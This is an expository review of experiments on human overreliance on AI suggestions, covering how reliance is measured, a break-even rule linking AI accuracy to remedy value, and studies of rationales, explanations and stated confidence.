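# Counter-arguments, rationales and stated confidence as remedies for overreliance on AI suggestions: the experimental evidence

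## Overreliance and how experiments measure it

Overreliance on AI means following an AI system's suggestion when the suggestion is wrong. A doctor may accept a mistaken diagnosis, or a programmer may accept code with a security hole. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, recall the lawyers who filed a court brief with six case citations that a language model had made up. The opposite mistake, underreliance, is rejecting a suggestion that is right. Ibrahim and colleagues trace this distinction to a 1997 typology by Parasuraman and Riley, who wrote about automation in general and called the two mistakes misuse and disuse.

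In lending, hiring and medicine, organisations often let an AI suggest and a person decide. According to *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023), much of the case for this arrangement is that the person will catch the AI's errors. People who follow wrong suggestions as well as right ones don't provide that check.

Experimenters have tried three remedies. A rationale gives reasons for the suggestion, as a written explanation, highlighted evidence or the reasoning trace a language model produces before answering. The hope is that people will recognise a bad suggestion by its bad reasons. Stated confidence tells the person how sure the AI is, as a percentage or in words, so that they can be more sceptical when it is less sure. A counter-argument is a reason why the suggestion may be wrong, or a case for another answer, which either the AI supplies or the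 person has to think up.

Counter-arguments, rationales and stated confidence could each lower overreliance in two ways. People might get better at spotting wrong suggestions, or they might just follow the AI less often, whether it is right or wrong. Several common measures do not distinguish between these effects, so it helps to examine the measures carefully before looking at any results.

### The standard experiment

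For each case, such as a loan application, a participant records a decision and then sees the AI's suggestion. One group sees only the suggestion, and another also sees the remedy being tested. The participant then keeps or changes the decision. Because the experimenter knows the correct answer to every case, they can sort the final decisions by whether the AI was right and whether the participant followed its suggestion, then compare the groups.

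The design comes from older research on how people take advice from each other, where a "judge" hears from an "advisor" and then decides. Ibrahim and colleagues date the surge of studies with an AI as the advisor to around 2020. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured reliance by what people did rather than how much trust they reported, and 20 of them used this design, in which participants decide, see the advice and decide again. Twenty of the 22 recruited lay people or online crowd workers, often for tasks in which they had no expertise and little at stake, and seven used a simulated AI. Whether the AI is simulated or real, the experimenter picks the cases and so decides how often it will be wrong, a choice that matters a great deal.

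Some experiments skip the first decision and show the suggestion immediately. Schoeffer and colleagues prefer this version, partly because many workplaces have no step where the person decides alone, and partly because people may anchor on their first answer and defend it. Their reanalysis of a 2022 image-classification experiment by Tejeda and colleagues gives some support to the worry about anchoring. Participants who had to answer first followed the AI less often than those who saw its suggestion immediately, and they were also less accurate. Asking for a first decision can therefore change the reliance it is meant to measure. Experimenters still ask for one because otherwise they can't see whether the AI changed anyone's mind.

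### What the measures count

In this report, overreliance is the share of wrong suggestions that people follow, unless a study defines it otherwise. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) use the term the same way in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. Underreliance is the share of right suggestions that people reject. Appropriate reliance is following the right suggestions and rejecting the wrong ones.

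Discrimination is the ability to tell right suggestions from wrong ones, as opposed to a general tendency to follow or reject them. It shows up as a gap between how often a person follows right suggestions and how often they follow wrong ones. Someone who follows 70% of both has no discrimination. If a warning lowers both figures to 40%, overreliance falls by 30 percentage points but discrimination remains zero.

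Real participants can come close to that. In a 2021 experiment by Liu and colleagues, an AI that was right about two-thirds of the time gave suggestions with explanations on a yes-or-no task. Schoeffer and colleagues calculated from its figures that participants followed about 85% of the right suggestions and 87% of the wrong ones. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports a later experiment in which participants were only somewhat selective. Those whose first answer differed from the AI's switched to its answer 48% of the time when it was right and 34% of the time when it was wrong.

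Those last two percentages are counted differently, because they leave out every case in which the person and the AI agreed from the start. If I have already decided to refuse a loan and the AI then suggests refusing it, my final refusal doesn't show that I followed its advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) states as a rule that reliance can't be inferred where the first decision and the advice coincide. That leaves four outcomes, since a person who started out right can keep their answer or switch to the AI's wrong one, and a person who started out wrong can keep their answer or switch to the AI's right one.

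Two ratios summarise them, and He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, are among those who use both:

relative AI reliance = switches to a right suggestion ÷ all cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right

relative self-reliance = right answers kept ÷ all cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong

One minus relative self-reliance gives overreliance only among wrong suggestions that the person initially disagreed with, which can differ greatly from overreliance among all wrong suggestions. Suppose the AI makes 20 wrong suggestions on yes-or-no questions. On 10 of them, the person had already given the same wrong answer and keeps it. On the other 10, the person had the right answer but switches to the wrong one 4 times. Overreliance is 14 out of 20, or 70%, among all wrong suggestions, but 4 out of 10, or 40%, among those the person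 initially disagreed with. The formula that Raees and Papangelis print in their appendix divides by every initial disagreement, including those in which the AI was right. If there were also 20 of those, the same behavior on the wrong suggestions would give an overreliance of 4 out of 30, or about 13%.

Which measure is better depends on the question. The count over disagreements measures how often the AI misleads people who would otherwise have been right, whereas the count over all wrong suggestions measures how many of the AI's errors end up in the final decisions, including errors the person would have made alone. The second measure deserves more attention than it usually gets in studies of counter-arguments. When the person and the AI have made the same mistake, a counter-argument may be the only thing on the screen that could prompt the person to correct it, and a study that looks only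 at disagreements will miss that correction.

Another measure is the share of accepted suggestions that are wrong, as opposed to the share of wrong suggestions that people accept. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) calls this false trust. It matters to anyone who receives only the approved decisions. But its denominator changes with people's behaviour, since someone who grows more suspicious accepts fewer suggestions, and the result also depends on how accurate the AI is.

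### One hundred decisions

In an invented example, an AI gives suggestions on 100 yes-or-no cases and is right on 80 and wrong on 20. At baseline, with no remedy, people follow 76 of the right suggestions and 14 of the wrong ones. They reject the other 6 wrong suggestions and so choose the right answer, since there are only two options. They therefore make 76 + 6 = 82 correct decisions, slightly more than the 80 the AI gets right alone.

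Two hypothetical remedies each reduce the number of wrong suggestions people follow to 8. The first makes people generally sceptical, so the number of right suggestions they follow also falls, to 68. The second helps them tell right suggestions from wrong ones, so they still follow 76 of the right ones.

| | Baseline | General scepticism | Better discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right suggestions followed (of 80) | 76 | 68 | 76 |
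| Wrong suggestions followed (of 20) | 14 | 8 | 8 |
| Overreliance | 70% | 40% | 40% |
| Underreliance | 5% | 15% | 5% |
| False trust | 15.6% | 10.5% | 9.5% |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 82 | 80 | 88 |

Under general scepticism, people make more mistakes than they did with no remedy, because they avoid 6 errors but reject 8 good suggestions they would otherwise have accepted. The two remedies would still look equally good in a study that reported only overreliance, since both reduce it from 70% to 40%.

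False trust is hardly any better at distinguishing the two cases. It falls from 14 in 90 accepted suggestions to 8 in 76 under general scepticism, and to 8 in 84 under better discrimination. Both look like clear improvements on the baseline, but they differ by only one percentage point, so a reader who saw a fall of that size in a published table could not tell which had happened.

Accuracy distinguishes the remedies here, but it can also mislead when used alone. Schoeffer and colleagues show that when people cannot tell right suggestions from wrong ones, and so follow the same share of each, their accuracy rises in a straight line with how often they follow the AI, as long as it is right more than half the time. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, going from following 70% of its suggestions to following 90% raises accuracy from 62% to 74%, even though nobody has learned to spot errors.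 Vasconcelos and colleagues raise the same doubt about studies in which the AI is much better than the people, where explanations may improve results only by signalling that the AI should be trusted blindly.

Schoeffer and colleagues address this by fixing the number of suggestions followed and measuring where people's accuracy falls between the worst and best possible with that number. At baseline people follow 90 suggestions, which allows between 70 and 90 correct decisions, depending on which suggestions they follow. Their 82 correct decisions are 0.6 of the way up that range. Under general scepticism they follow 76, the range is 56 to 96, and their 80 correct decisions are again 0.6 of the way up, so by this measure their judgement hasn't improved. Under better discrimination they follow 84, the range is 64 to 96, and their 88 correct decisions are 0.75 of the way up.

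Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, leads to nearly the same conclusion. It assumes that each suggestion strikes a person as more or less plausible, and that the person follows those above some threshold. A remedy can raise the threshold, or it can make right and wrong suggestions look more different from each other. The usual index of that difference, which assumes bell curves of equal width, is 1.1 at baseline, 1.3 under general scepticism and 1.9 under better discrimination, so general scepticism mostly raised the threshold. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar split by comparing people with an ideally rational decision-maker who faces the same task. It measures separately the loss from following the AI too often or too seldom and the loss from failing to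 distinguish cases where people should follow it from cases where they shouldn't.

### The break-even rule

Reducing overreliance can increase underreliance. In *Beyond Recommender* (2024), an AI in the role of devil's advocate, which argues against a position whatever its merits, lowered overreliance but raised underreliance, whether the AI was strong or weak. Vasconcelos and colleagues report a similar result from earlier work on cognitive forcing functions, interface steps that make people think before they accept a suggestion. People followed fewer wrong suggestions, but also fewer right ones.

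Whether such a trade is worth making depends on how often the AI is right. Call that share p. In a yes-or-no task a decision comes out correct in exactly two situations, when the person follows a right suggestion and when the person rejects a wrong one. Right suggestions make up a share p of the cases, and people follow all of them except the share that counts as underreliance. Wrong suggestions make up the remaining 1 − p, and people reject all of them except the share that counts as overreliance. So:

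accuracy = p × (1 − underreliance) + (1 − p) × (1 − overreliance)

Write this down once for the group without the remedy and once for the group with it, and subtract. The constant terms cancel, which leaves:

**change in accuracy = (1 − p) × fall in overreliance − p × rise in underreliance**

The general scepticism of the example lowered overreliance by 30 points and raised underreliance by 10. Keep those two numbers and vary only the AI:

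| AI accuracy (p) | Gained on wrong suggestions | Lost on right suggestions | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15 points | 5 points | +10 points |
| 0.8 | 6 points | 8 points | −2 points |
| 0.95 | 1.5 points | 9.5 points | −8 points |

The same change in behaviour makes decisions much better with the first AI and much worse with the last. It breaks even when the AI is right 75% of the time (p = 0.75). In general, a remedy helps only if overreliance falls by more than p / (1 − p) times the rise in underreliance. That multiplier is 1 when the AI is right half the time, 4 when it is right 80% of the time, and 19 at 95%.

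Many experiments nonetheless make the AI wrong on about half the cases, as Palod and colleagues did with four problems out of eight. A high error rate makes overreliance measurable, since a participant who sees eight cases from an AI with 95% accuracy will most likely never meet a wrong suggestion. But it also biases the comparison towards remedies that induce doubt. With an AI that is wrong half the time, the people in the example would score 62.5% at baseline, 72.5% under general scepticism and 77.5% under better discrimination, so general scepticism would give two-thirds of the benefit of telling right suggestions from wrong ones. With an AI that is 80% accurate, general scepticism would lower their score.

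People start out following nearly all of an AI's correct suggestions and most of its wrong ones. When they become more skeptical, they reject many more wrong suggestions but few more correct ones, because the correct ones are mostly far above their threshold for acceptance and the wrong ones are closer to it. Increasing doubt therefore nearly always looks beneficial when measured in percentage points. If the AI is wrong half the time, a percentage point of rejecting correct suggestions matters exactly as much as a percentage point of following wrong ones, but the two are rarely equal outside the laboratory.

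A study can avoid this problem by reporting both rates separately, so that readers can combine them with the accuracy of the AI they care about. Not all studies report both. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 measured overreliance and only 8 measured underreliance. For yes-or-no tasks, readers can calculate the missing rate if the study gives the AI's accuracy, the share of suggestions people followed and people's final accuracy. Adding the three percentages, subtracting 100 and halving the result gives the right suggestions followed as a percentage of all cases. (At baseline in the example, 80 + 90 + 82 − 100 = 152, and half of that is 76.) Schoeffer and colleagues built a small online tool that solves the same equations.

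The rule assumes that the two rates stay the same when p changes, but they probably don't. Schoeffer and colleagues cite experiments in which people quickly came to over-rely on highly accurate automation and under-relied on unreliable automation. Overreliance on a very good AI may therefore start higher than it did in the laboratory, which would leave a remedy more room to lower it.

Accuracy also weights both mistakes equally. If following a wrong suggestion does much more harm than rejecting a right one, a remedy can lower accuracy and still be worth having. For the trade of 30 points against 10, the harm would have to be more than 1.3 times as great with an AI that is right 80% of the time, and more than 6 times as great with one that is right 95% of the time. That might easily be true in a hospital, but someone has to argue it for the particular decision, because a fall in overreliance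 doesn't measure how harmful each mistake is.

When there are more than two possible answers, doubting suggestions helps less, because a person who rightly rejects a suggestion may still pick another wrong answer. If that happens half the time, the gain on wrong suggestions is halved and the break-even point for the same trade drops from 0.75 to 0.6. The measures in this section also assume that a suggestion is simply right or wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people who work with language models often go back and forth over many turns and use one part of an answer while ignoring another, so there may be no single moment of following or rejecting to count. The measures fit a diagnosis or a loan decision much better than a jointly written report.

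As AI systems improve, reducing overreliance raises accuracy by less. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, a remedy that cut overreliance from 70% to zero would raise accuracy by only 3.5 points, and a rise in underreliance of just under 4 points would cancel that gain. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that overreliance still matters with more capable systems, because their errors are more convincing and harder to detect, and people will still have to oversee them for legal and social reasons. A remedy therefore has to help people reject wrong suggestions that are both rarer and harder to recognise, while leaving their use of the right ones almost unchanged.

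## Rationales that support the suggestion

A rationale can help people check an AI's suggestion, or it can persuade them to follow the suggestion without checking. Suppose an AI suggests refusing a loan because the applicant has missed three payments. A reviewer who opens the file and finds no missed payments has a good reason to reject the suggestion. But if the reviewer doesn't open the file, they may follow the suggestion more readily just because the AI gave a reason.

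The two effects look different in the data. When people use rationales as evidence, they follow fewer wrong suggestions and at least as many right ones. When rationales only persuade, people follow more suggestions of both kinds, so underreliance falls and overreliance rises.

### Explanations that didn't improve decisions

By 2020 several experiments had found that people decide more accurately when an AI explains its suggestions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that, in the experiments they compared, the AI alone did better than people working with its help. In one, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone got 51% right, the AI got 87%, and people with the AI got 75%. The explanations could therefore have raised scores just by making people follow the AI more often.

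Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as the people. Crowd workers judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive or negative, with help from an AI that was right 84% of the time. Other workers answered 20 questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with an AI that was right 65% of the time. Each condition had about 100 workers. Everyone who got the AI's help saw its stated confidence, and some also saw a rationale. The rationale was highlighted text in the reviews and a short written argument on the LSAT questions. Workers on the review tasks earned an extra bonus for scores above 90%, which they couldn't reach by following every suggestion.

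The rationales made no significant difference to accuracy on any of the three tasks. On beer reviews, workers got 89% right with stated confidence alone and 88% when they also saw reasons for the suggested answer. But on beer reviews and LSAT questions, workers who saw such reasons tended to do better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong, as we would expect if the reasons persuaded them to accept its suggestions. These opposite changes nearly cancelled out in the beer review average. Highlights chosen by a human did not significantly improve on the machine's.

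Book reviews were the exception. When the AI was wrong about them, workers who saw a rationale did about 5% better than those who saw only the AI's confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes on these reviews were obvious, and that people may have learned from them to rely on it less. But this doesn't quite explain the difference, because the workers who saw only the confidence saw the same mistakes.

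### Mazes and the cost of checking

Bansal's result doesn't show whether people checked the rationales and missed the errors, or never checked. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people often don't check because it isn't worth the effort. A person who sees a suggestion can follow it, solve the task alone, or use the rationale to check it. Following takes almost no effort but gives a wrong answer whenever the AI is wrong, while the other two options take effort but catch errors. Vasconcelos and colleagues propose that people weigh the effort and the risk of error against what a right answer is worth to them, mostly without being aware of it, and take the option that seems best.

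In many earlier experiments, checking the AI's answer took about as much effort as solving the problem. To check a written rationale for a reading-comprehension answer, for example, you have to read the passage, which is most of the work of answering the question. Such a rationale doesn't make checking any more attractive, so people who would have followed the AI without it still do.

Vasconcelos and colleagues set this out in words, but a simplified version in symbols makes it easier to see what follows. Let R be the value of a right answer, s the effort of solving the task, c the effort of checking the rationale and p the share of suggestions that are right. Assume that checking always exposes an error, and that a person who finds one then solves the task correctly. On average, the options are worth:

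following = p × R

solving alone = R − s

checking = R − c − (1 − p) × s

Checking the suggestion is therefore better than following it unchecked when c is less than (1 − p) × (R − s), and better than solving the problem alone when c is less than p × s.

Suppose a right answer pays 50 cents and the AI is right 80% of the time. Without a rationale, people do better solving the task themselves than following the AI only if solving it takes less than 10 cents' worth of effort. On an easy task that takes 5 cents' worth, they solve it themselves and catch the AI's errors, so a rationale has little overreliance to remove. On a hard task that takes 20 cents' worth, they follow the AI, and a rationale changes this only if checking it takes less than 6 cents' worth of effort. If a right answer pays 1 cent, they follow the AI on both tasks.

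To test the account, Vasconcelos and colleagues varied the effort a task required. They asked people which of four exits a maze led to, using easy (10 by 10 squares), medium (25 by 25) and hard (50 by 50) mazes. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in a pilot. Some participants also saw a highlighted path from the start to the suggested exit. When the suggestion was wrong, this path always went through a wall, so anyone who traced it would find the error.

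In the first experiment, with 340 people, half saw the highlighted path and half saw only the suggestion. The second compared the 170 people who had seen the highlighted path with 170 new participants who saw a written one ("left, up, right" and so on). In the fourth, 114 people worked on hard mazes and earned either 1 cent or 50 cents for each right answer. The table gives the estimated fall in overreliance on the statistical model's scale, not in percentage points. An effect counts as credible if its 95% interval excludes zero.

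| Comparison | Mazes | Fall in overreliance (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted path instead of suggestion only | Easy | 0.16 (−1.68 to 2.17) |
| Highlighted path instead of suggestion only | Medium | 0.92 (−0.31 to 2.08) |
| Highlighted path instead of suggestion only | Hard | 1.74 (0.89 to 2.76) |
| Highlighted path instead of written path | Medium | 1.63 (0.56 to 2.78) |
| Highlighted path instead of written path | Hard | 1.63 (0.69 to 2.57) |
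| 50-cent reward instead of 1 cent | Hard | 0.93 (0.41 to 1.46) |

The highlighted path lowered overreliance only on hard mazes. Vasconcelos and colleagues correctly predicted no effect on easy mazes but expected one on medium mazes, which they suggest may not have been hard enough. Accuracy on hard mazes also rose. If people had simply doubted the AI more in general, accuracy would probably not have risen, because the AI was right 80% of the time. The comparison with written paths is more informative, because both versions gave the same information and differed mainly in how hard they were to check. People who saw the written path relied on wrong suggestions about as much as people who saw no rationale.

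A smaller exploratory experiment made the errors even easier to see by turning the path blue after it crossed a wall. Overreliance fell to 0%, though only 15 people saw this version. In a last experiment, 76 participants assigned a higher monetary value to rationales that were easier to understand and to those for harder mazes.

The maze rationales were designed to show a visibly broken path when, and only when, the suggestion was wrong. Real AI systems offer no such guarantee, and a system that could reliably highlight its own mistakes wouldn't need a person to check for them.

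### Clinicians and biased models

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested rationales that also exposed errors, but only to someone who could interpret them. They gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused it. Each clinician saw two cases without an AI and six with one, and the AI was deliberately biased in three of those six.

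One biased model rated patients aged 80 or over as highly likely to have pneumonia. About half the clinicians also saw a heatmap marking the parts of the X-ray that the model had used. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heatmaps for this kind of model highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, rather than the lungs.

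Without an AI, clinicians got 73.0% of diagnoses right. The biased models lowered this by 11.3 percentage points without heatmaps and by 9.1 points with them. The 2.3-point difference was not significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The heatmaps may therefore have undone a good part of the harm or none of it, but clearly not all of it. With the standard model, accuracy rose by 2.9 points without heatmaps and 4.4 points with them.

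The cost-benefit account offers a plausible reason, since benefiting from the heatmap was much harder than tracing a line into a wall. A clinician had to know what the colours meant, notice that the marked areas had nothing to do with pneumonia, conclude that the model's prediction was worthless, and then make the diagnosis without it.

Heatmaps add little even when nobody has biased the model. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's suggestion, and 88.5% with both the suggestion and a heatmap. The improvement from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant.

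### Explanations written by language models

Language models usually give reasons without being asked, and they can write a fluent paragraph in support of almost any answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested how such paragraphs affect people who don't know the answer. Their 308 American participants answered hard yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each participant saw answers from an invented language model called Theta, and half of these answers were wrong. An answer appeared alone, with an explanation, with three links to sources, or with both an explanation and links. The researchers produced the explanations by asking ChatGPT why the right answer was correct, and then why the wrong answer was correct.

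| | Answer only | Explanation | Sources | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers followed | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Wrong answers followed | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Gap (right minus wrong) | −11.0 | −4.6 | +5.2 | +3.0 |

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people who saw only the AI's answer followed wrong answers more often than right ones. This happened because the researchers kept only questions that fewer than half of their pilot participants got right, so the wrong answer usually seemed more plausible.

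Explanations raised both rates, as persuasion would. The rise was larger for right answers, but Kim and colleagues don't list that difference among their significant results. Participants also rated how well each response justified its answer, on a scale from 1 to 7, and gave explanations of right and wrong answers almost the same average score (5.52 and 5.51). Explanations also made participants much less likely to want to ask a follow-up question, whether Theta was right or wrong.

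With sources, by contrast, people followed more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones, and here the difference was significant. When Theta was wrong, participants who clicked on a link found the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't click. Those who clicked also took about twice as long. Participants chose whether to click, so some of this gap may be because those who did were more careful. The links were also real and mostly accurate, which isn't true of every source a language model cites, and 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one.

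Adding an explanation to the sources led people to follow 6.5 percentage points more of the AI's right answers and 8.7 points more of its wrong ones. By the break-even rule, that improves accuracy when the AI is right more than about 57% of the time. Persuasion can therefore improve decisions without helping people tell right answers from wrong ones, particularly among people who reject too many right suggestions. This is the argument for showing rationales only to users who distrust the AI.

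Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In the one for Brazil, Theta answered yes but put Brazil's population at about 213 million and South America's at about 430 million, which means Brazil has only about half of the continent's people. People followed wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. Kim and colleagues didn't assign the contradictions at random, so the three questions may have differed in other ways. None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment can't show whether a contradiction would also have led people to reject right answers.

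In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 participants a picture and a description of a situation, along with an AI's verdict on whether it was morally acceptable and the reasoning behind that verdict. They either left the reasoning intact or deliberately introduced a flaw by removing an important step, adding a contradiction or adding an invented detail. They then asked whether the reasoning contained an error, and how far the participant agreed with the verdict on a scale from 1 to 7.

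| Reasoning | Reported an error | Agreement with the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 15.5% | 4.21 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 |

People noticed most contradictions and invented details but missed most omissions, even though the question had alerted them to look for errors. Park and colleagues also examined unedited reasoning from six AI models and found that omissions, the flaw people were worst at noticing, were the most common.

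People had about 39% lower odds of reporting an error when the tone was confident, with phrases such as "without doubt", than when it was neutral. The confident tone had no significant effect on their agreement or trust. The estimate covers intact and flawed reasoning together, so people may have missed more flaws or become less willing to report any.

Noticing flaws in the reasoning helps people detect wrong suggestions only if those flaws are more common behind wrong suggestions than right ones. Park and colleagues used the same kinds of flaw with right and wrong verdicts, so someone who rejected every verdict with flawed reasoning would have rejected as many right ones as wrong ones and been no better at telling them apart.

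### Puzzles and law questions

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, showed participants the AI's suggestion and its rationale one at a time to separate their effects. In their first experiment, 27 master's students solved visual puzzles by working out the missing picture in a pattern. They answered alone, then saw the AI's suggestion, then either a written explanation from the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heatmap from a specialised puzzle-solving model. They could change their answer after the suggestion and again after the rationale.

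Accuracy was 37.0% when participants answered alone, 49.8% after they saw the AI's suggestion and 48.8% after they saw the rationale. Their confidence barely changed after the suggestion but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5 after the rationale. The rationale thus made them more confident but not more accurate. It also didn't help them recover from the AI's mistakes. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy was 33.7% both before and after the rationale. With only 27 participants, though, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect.

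A second experiment used similar puzzles, with 20 students in each group and an AI that was right on six out of ten. Again, no rationale significantly improved accuracy over the suggestion alone. But in a third experiment, which used LSAT questions, explanations from ChatGPT-5 did improve accuracy.

| LSAT questions | Suggestion only | Expert explanation | ChatGPT-5 explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
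| Right suggestions followed | 62.5% | 68.3% | 89.2% |
| Wrong suggestions corrected | 27.5% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| Accuracy | 48.5% | 55.5% | 72.5% |

Persuasion alone can't explain this result, because it would have lowered the share of wrong suggestions that people corrected. With ChatGPT-5's explanations, students also did better than the AI, which was right 60% of the time. The study is the best evidence here that an ordinary written rationale can improve discrimination, but it had only 20 students per group and four wrong suggestions per student. Cohen and colleagues also report identical test statistics for corrections and accuracy, which suggests a copying mistake, so the improvement in corrections is less certain than the one in accuracy.

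Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations suit LSAT questions because both are verbal arguments, whereas a student has to translate words into shapes to use an explanation of a visual puzzle. That fits the cost-benefit account, since a student can compare an argument with the question directly. But the experiments also differed in the AI model and the quality of its explanations, and the researchers say they can't tell which difference mattered.

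### Errors that people can find

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people working with an AI against the better of the person or the AI alone. Neither explanations nor stated confidence significantly changed how the combination compared. This average mixes rationales that people can easily check with rationales they can't, and it measures performance rather than discrimination between right and wrong suggestions. It is good evidence against adding explanations by default, but it doesn't rule out that some kinds help.

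The best predictor of whether a rationale helps people tell right suggestions from wrong ones is how easy it makes the wrong ones to recognise. The rationale needs a flaw that appears mostly when the suggestion is wrong and that people can find with little effort. Theta's consistent explanations lacked a visible flaw. The clinicians' heatmaps had one, but finding it took several steps of interpretation. The highlighted maze paths met both requirements. Useful sources come close because they let people compare the answer with something the AI didn't write.

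Only the maze experiments deliberately varied how much effort checking took, so for the other studies this is an interpretation made after the results were known. A direct test would give people the same wrong suggestions from a language model and randomly vary how easily they could check the reasons. It would also include right suggestions with careless mistakes in their reasons.

People may not read even a rationale that meets both requirements if the AI is rarely wrong, because checking then earns them less. In the earlier example of a hard task with a 50-cent reward, checking was worth up to 6 cents of effort when the AI was right 80% of the time, but would be worth only 1.5 cents if it were right 95% of the time.

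## Stated confidence, calibrated and uncalibrated

Stated confidence can help people decide which suggestions are worth checking. Suppose the AI that is right 95% of the time states 60% confidence in one suggestion in ten, and 60% of those suggestions are right. Checking each of them is then worth up to 12 cents instead of 1.5, and people can follow the rest without checking.

This only works if the percentages are accurate. An AI is calibrated if, for every level of confidence c,

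P(suggestion is right | stated confidence = c) = c

Suppose an AI makes 60 suggestions with 90% confidence and 40 with 60% confidence. It is calibrated if 54 of the 60 and 24 of the 40 are right, which makes 78 right out of 100. If it instead gave all 100 suggestions 78% confidence, it would still be calibrated, but its confidence wouldn't help anyone find the 22 mistakes.

### When the display adds nothing

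Knowing that a suggestion is doubtful helps only if the person can do better than follow it. Suppose a person working alone gets 55% of these 100 cases right, whatever the AI's confidence. They get 78 right if they follow every suggestion, but only 76 (54 + 22) if they use their own answers wherever the AI's confidence is 60%. The display correctly identified the suggestions most likely to be wrong, but acting on it lowered the person's accuracy. Whenever the AI's lowest confidence exceeds the person's accuracy, and the person has no separate information about the case, following every suggestion is best and the display cannot improve their accuracy.

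This changes if the person has separate information. If they got 70% of the low-confidence cases right, using their own answers there would give 54 + 28 = 82 correct answers. Even someone who gets only 55% of those cases right can gain a little by recognising the few they are good at.

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested a display of calibrated confidence on people who could add little to the AI's predictions. They gave 72 crowd workers eight facts about a person from 1994 census data, such as age and occupation, and asked whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. Workers answered first and then chose between their own prediction and the AI's. Half of them saw the AI's confidence, stated as the number of times out of 10 it was right about similar people. The researchers drew equal numbers of cases from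 five bands of confidence between 50% and 100%, so low-confidence suggestions were common.

When the AI's confidence was displayed, workers switched to its prediction more often if that confidence was above 80%, whereas without the display they switched about equally often in every confidence band. So they used the information, but their final accuracy didn't significantly improve. Workers alone were right 65% of the time and the AI 75%, and the AI was more accurate in every band. When the AI's confidence was high, workers mostly agreed with it already, so there were few answers to change, but when it was low, their own answers were no better than the AI's.

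Zhang and colleagues also told half the workers that they had a fact the AI lacked, marital status. This made no significant difference to how often they switched, but the AI was almost as accurate without that fact, so the workers' advantage was small. Each combination of conditions had only nine workers, so the experiment could have missed a modest gain in accuracy, but the result agrees with the pooled estimate by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which stated confidence made no significant difference.

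### Meal planning and quiz teams

Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, found a more favourable result. Their 108 participants answered 20 questions about planning meals for people with diabetes. They answered each question first on their own, then with the AI's suggestion, and then with one of six additions to the interface. The 18 people who saw the AI's confidence alongside their own became significantly more accurate (p = 0.004) but didn't report more trust in the AI.

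Participants had plenty of room for improvement when they first saw the suggestions: they abandoned 94 of 203 right answers (46%) when the AI was wrong and corrected 200 of 481 wrong answers (42%) when it was right. Their later gain in accuracy could have come from getting better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones, but it has other possible explanations. The AI was right in 77.5% of cases, so following it more often would also have raised accuracy, and participants had a third chance to think about each question. Because the groups were also small, the finding is encouraging but weak evidence that confidence levels improved reliance.

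In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 experienced trivia players in two tournaments, with questions written to exploit the different weaknesses of people and AI systems. In one part of the game, a team gave its own answer and then saw answers from two AIs, each with a confidence score and an explanation. The AIs used older models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The teams were right 42.8% of the time before seeing the AIs' answers and 81.7% of the time afterward. An AI picked at random was right 59.4% of the time.

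Confidence scores contributed little to this. One researcher watched recordings of the games and noted what the teams cited when they revised an answer.

| Reason for the revised answer | Share of revisions | Right |
|---|---|---|
| The AIs agreed | 54.8% | 100% |
| The team's own knowledge | 35.0% | 92.4% |
| Confidence scores | 2.2% | 52.3% |

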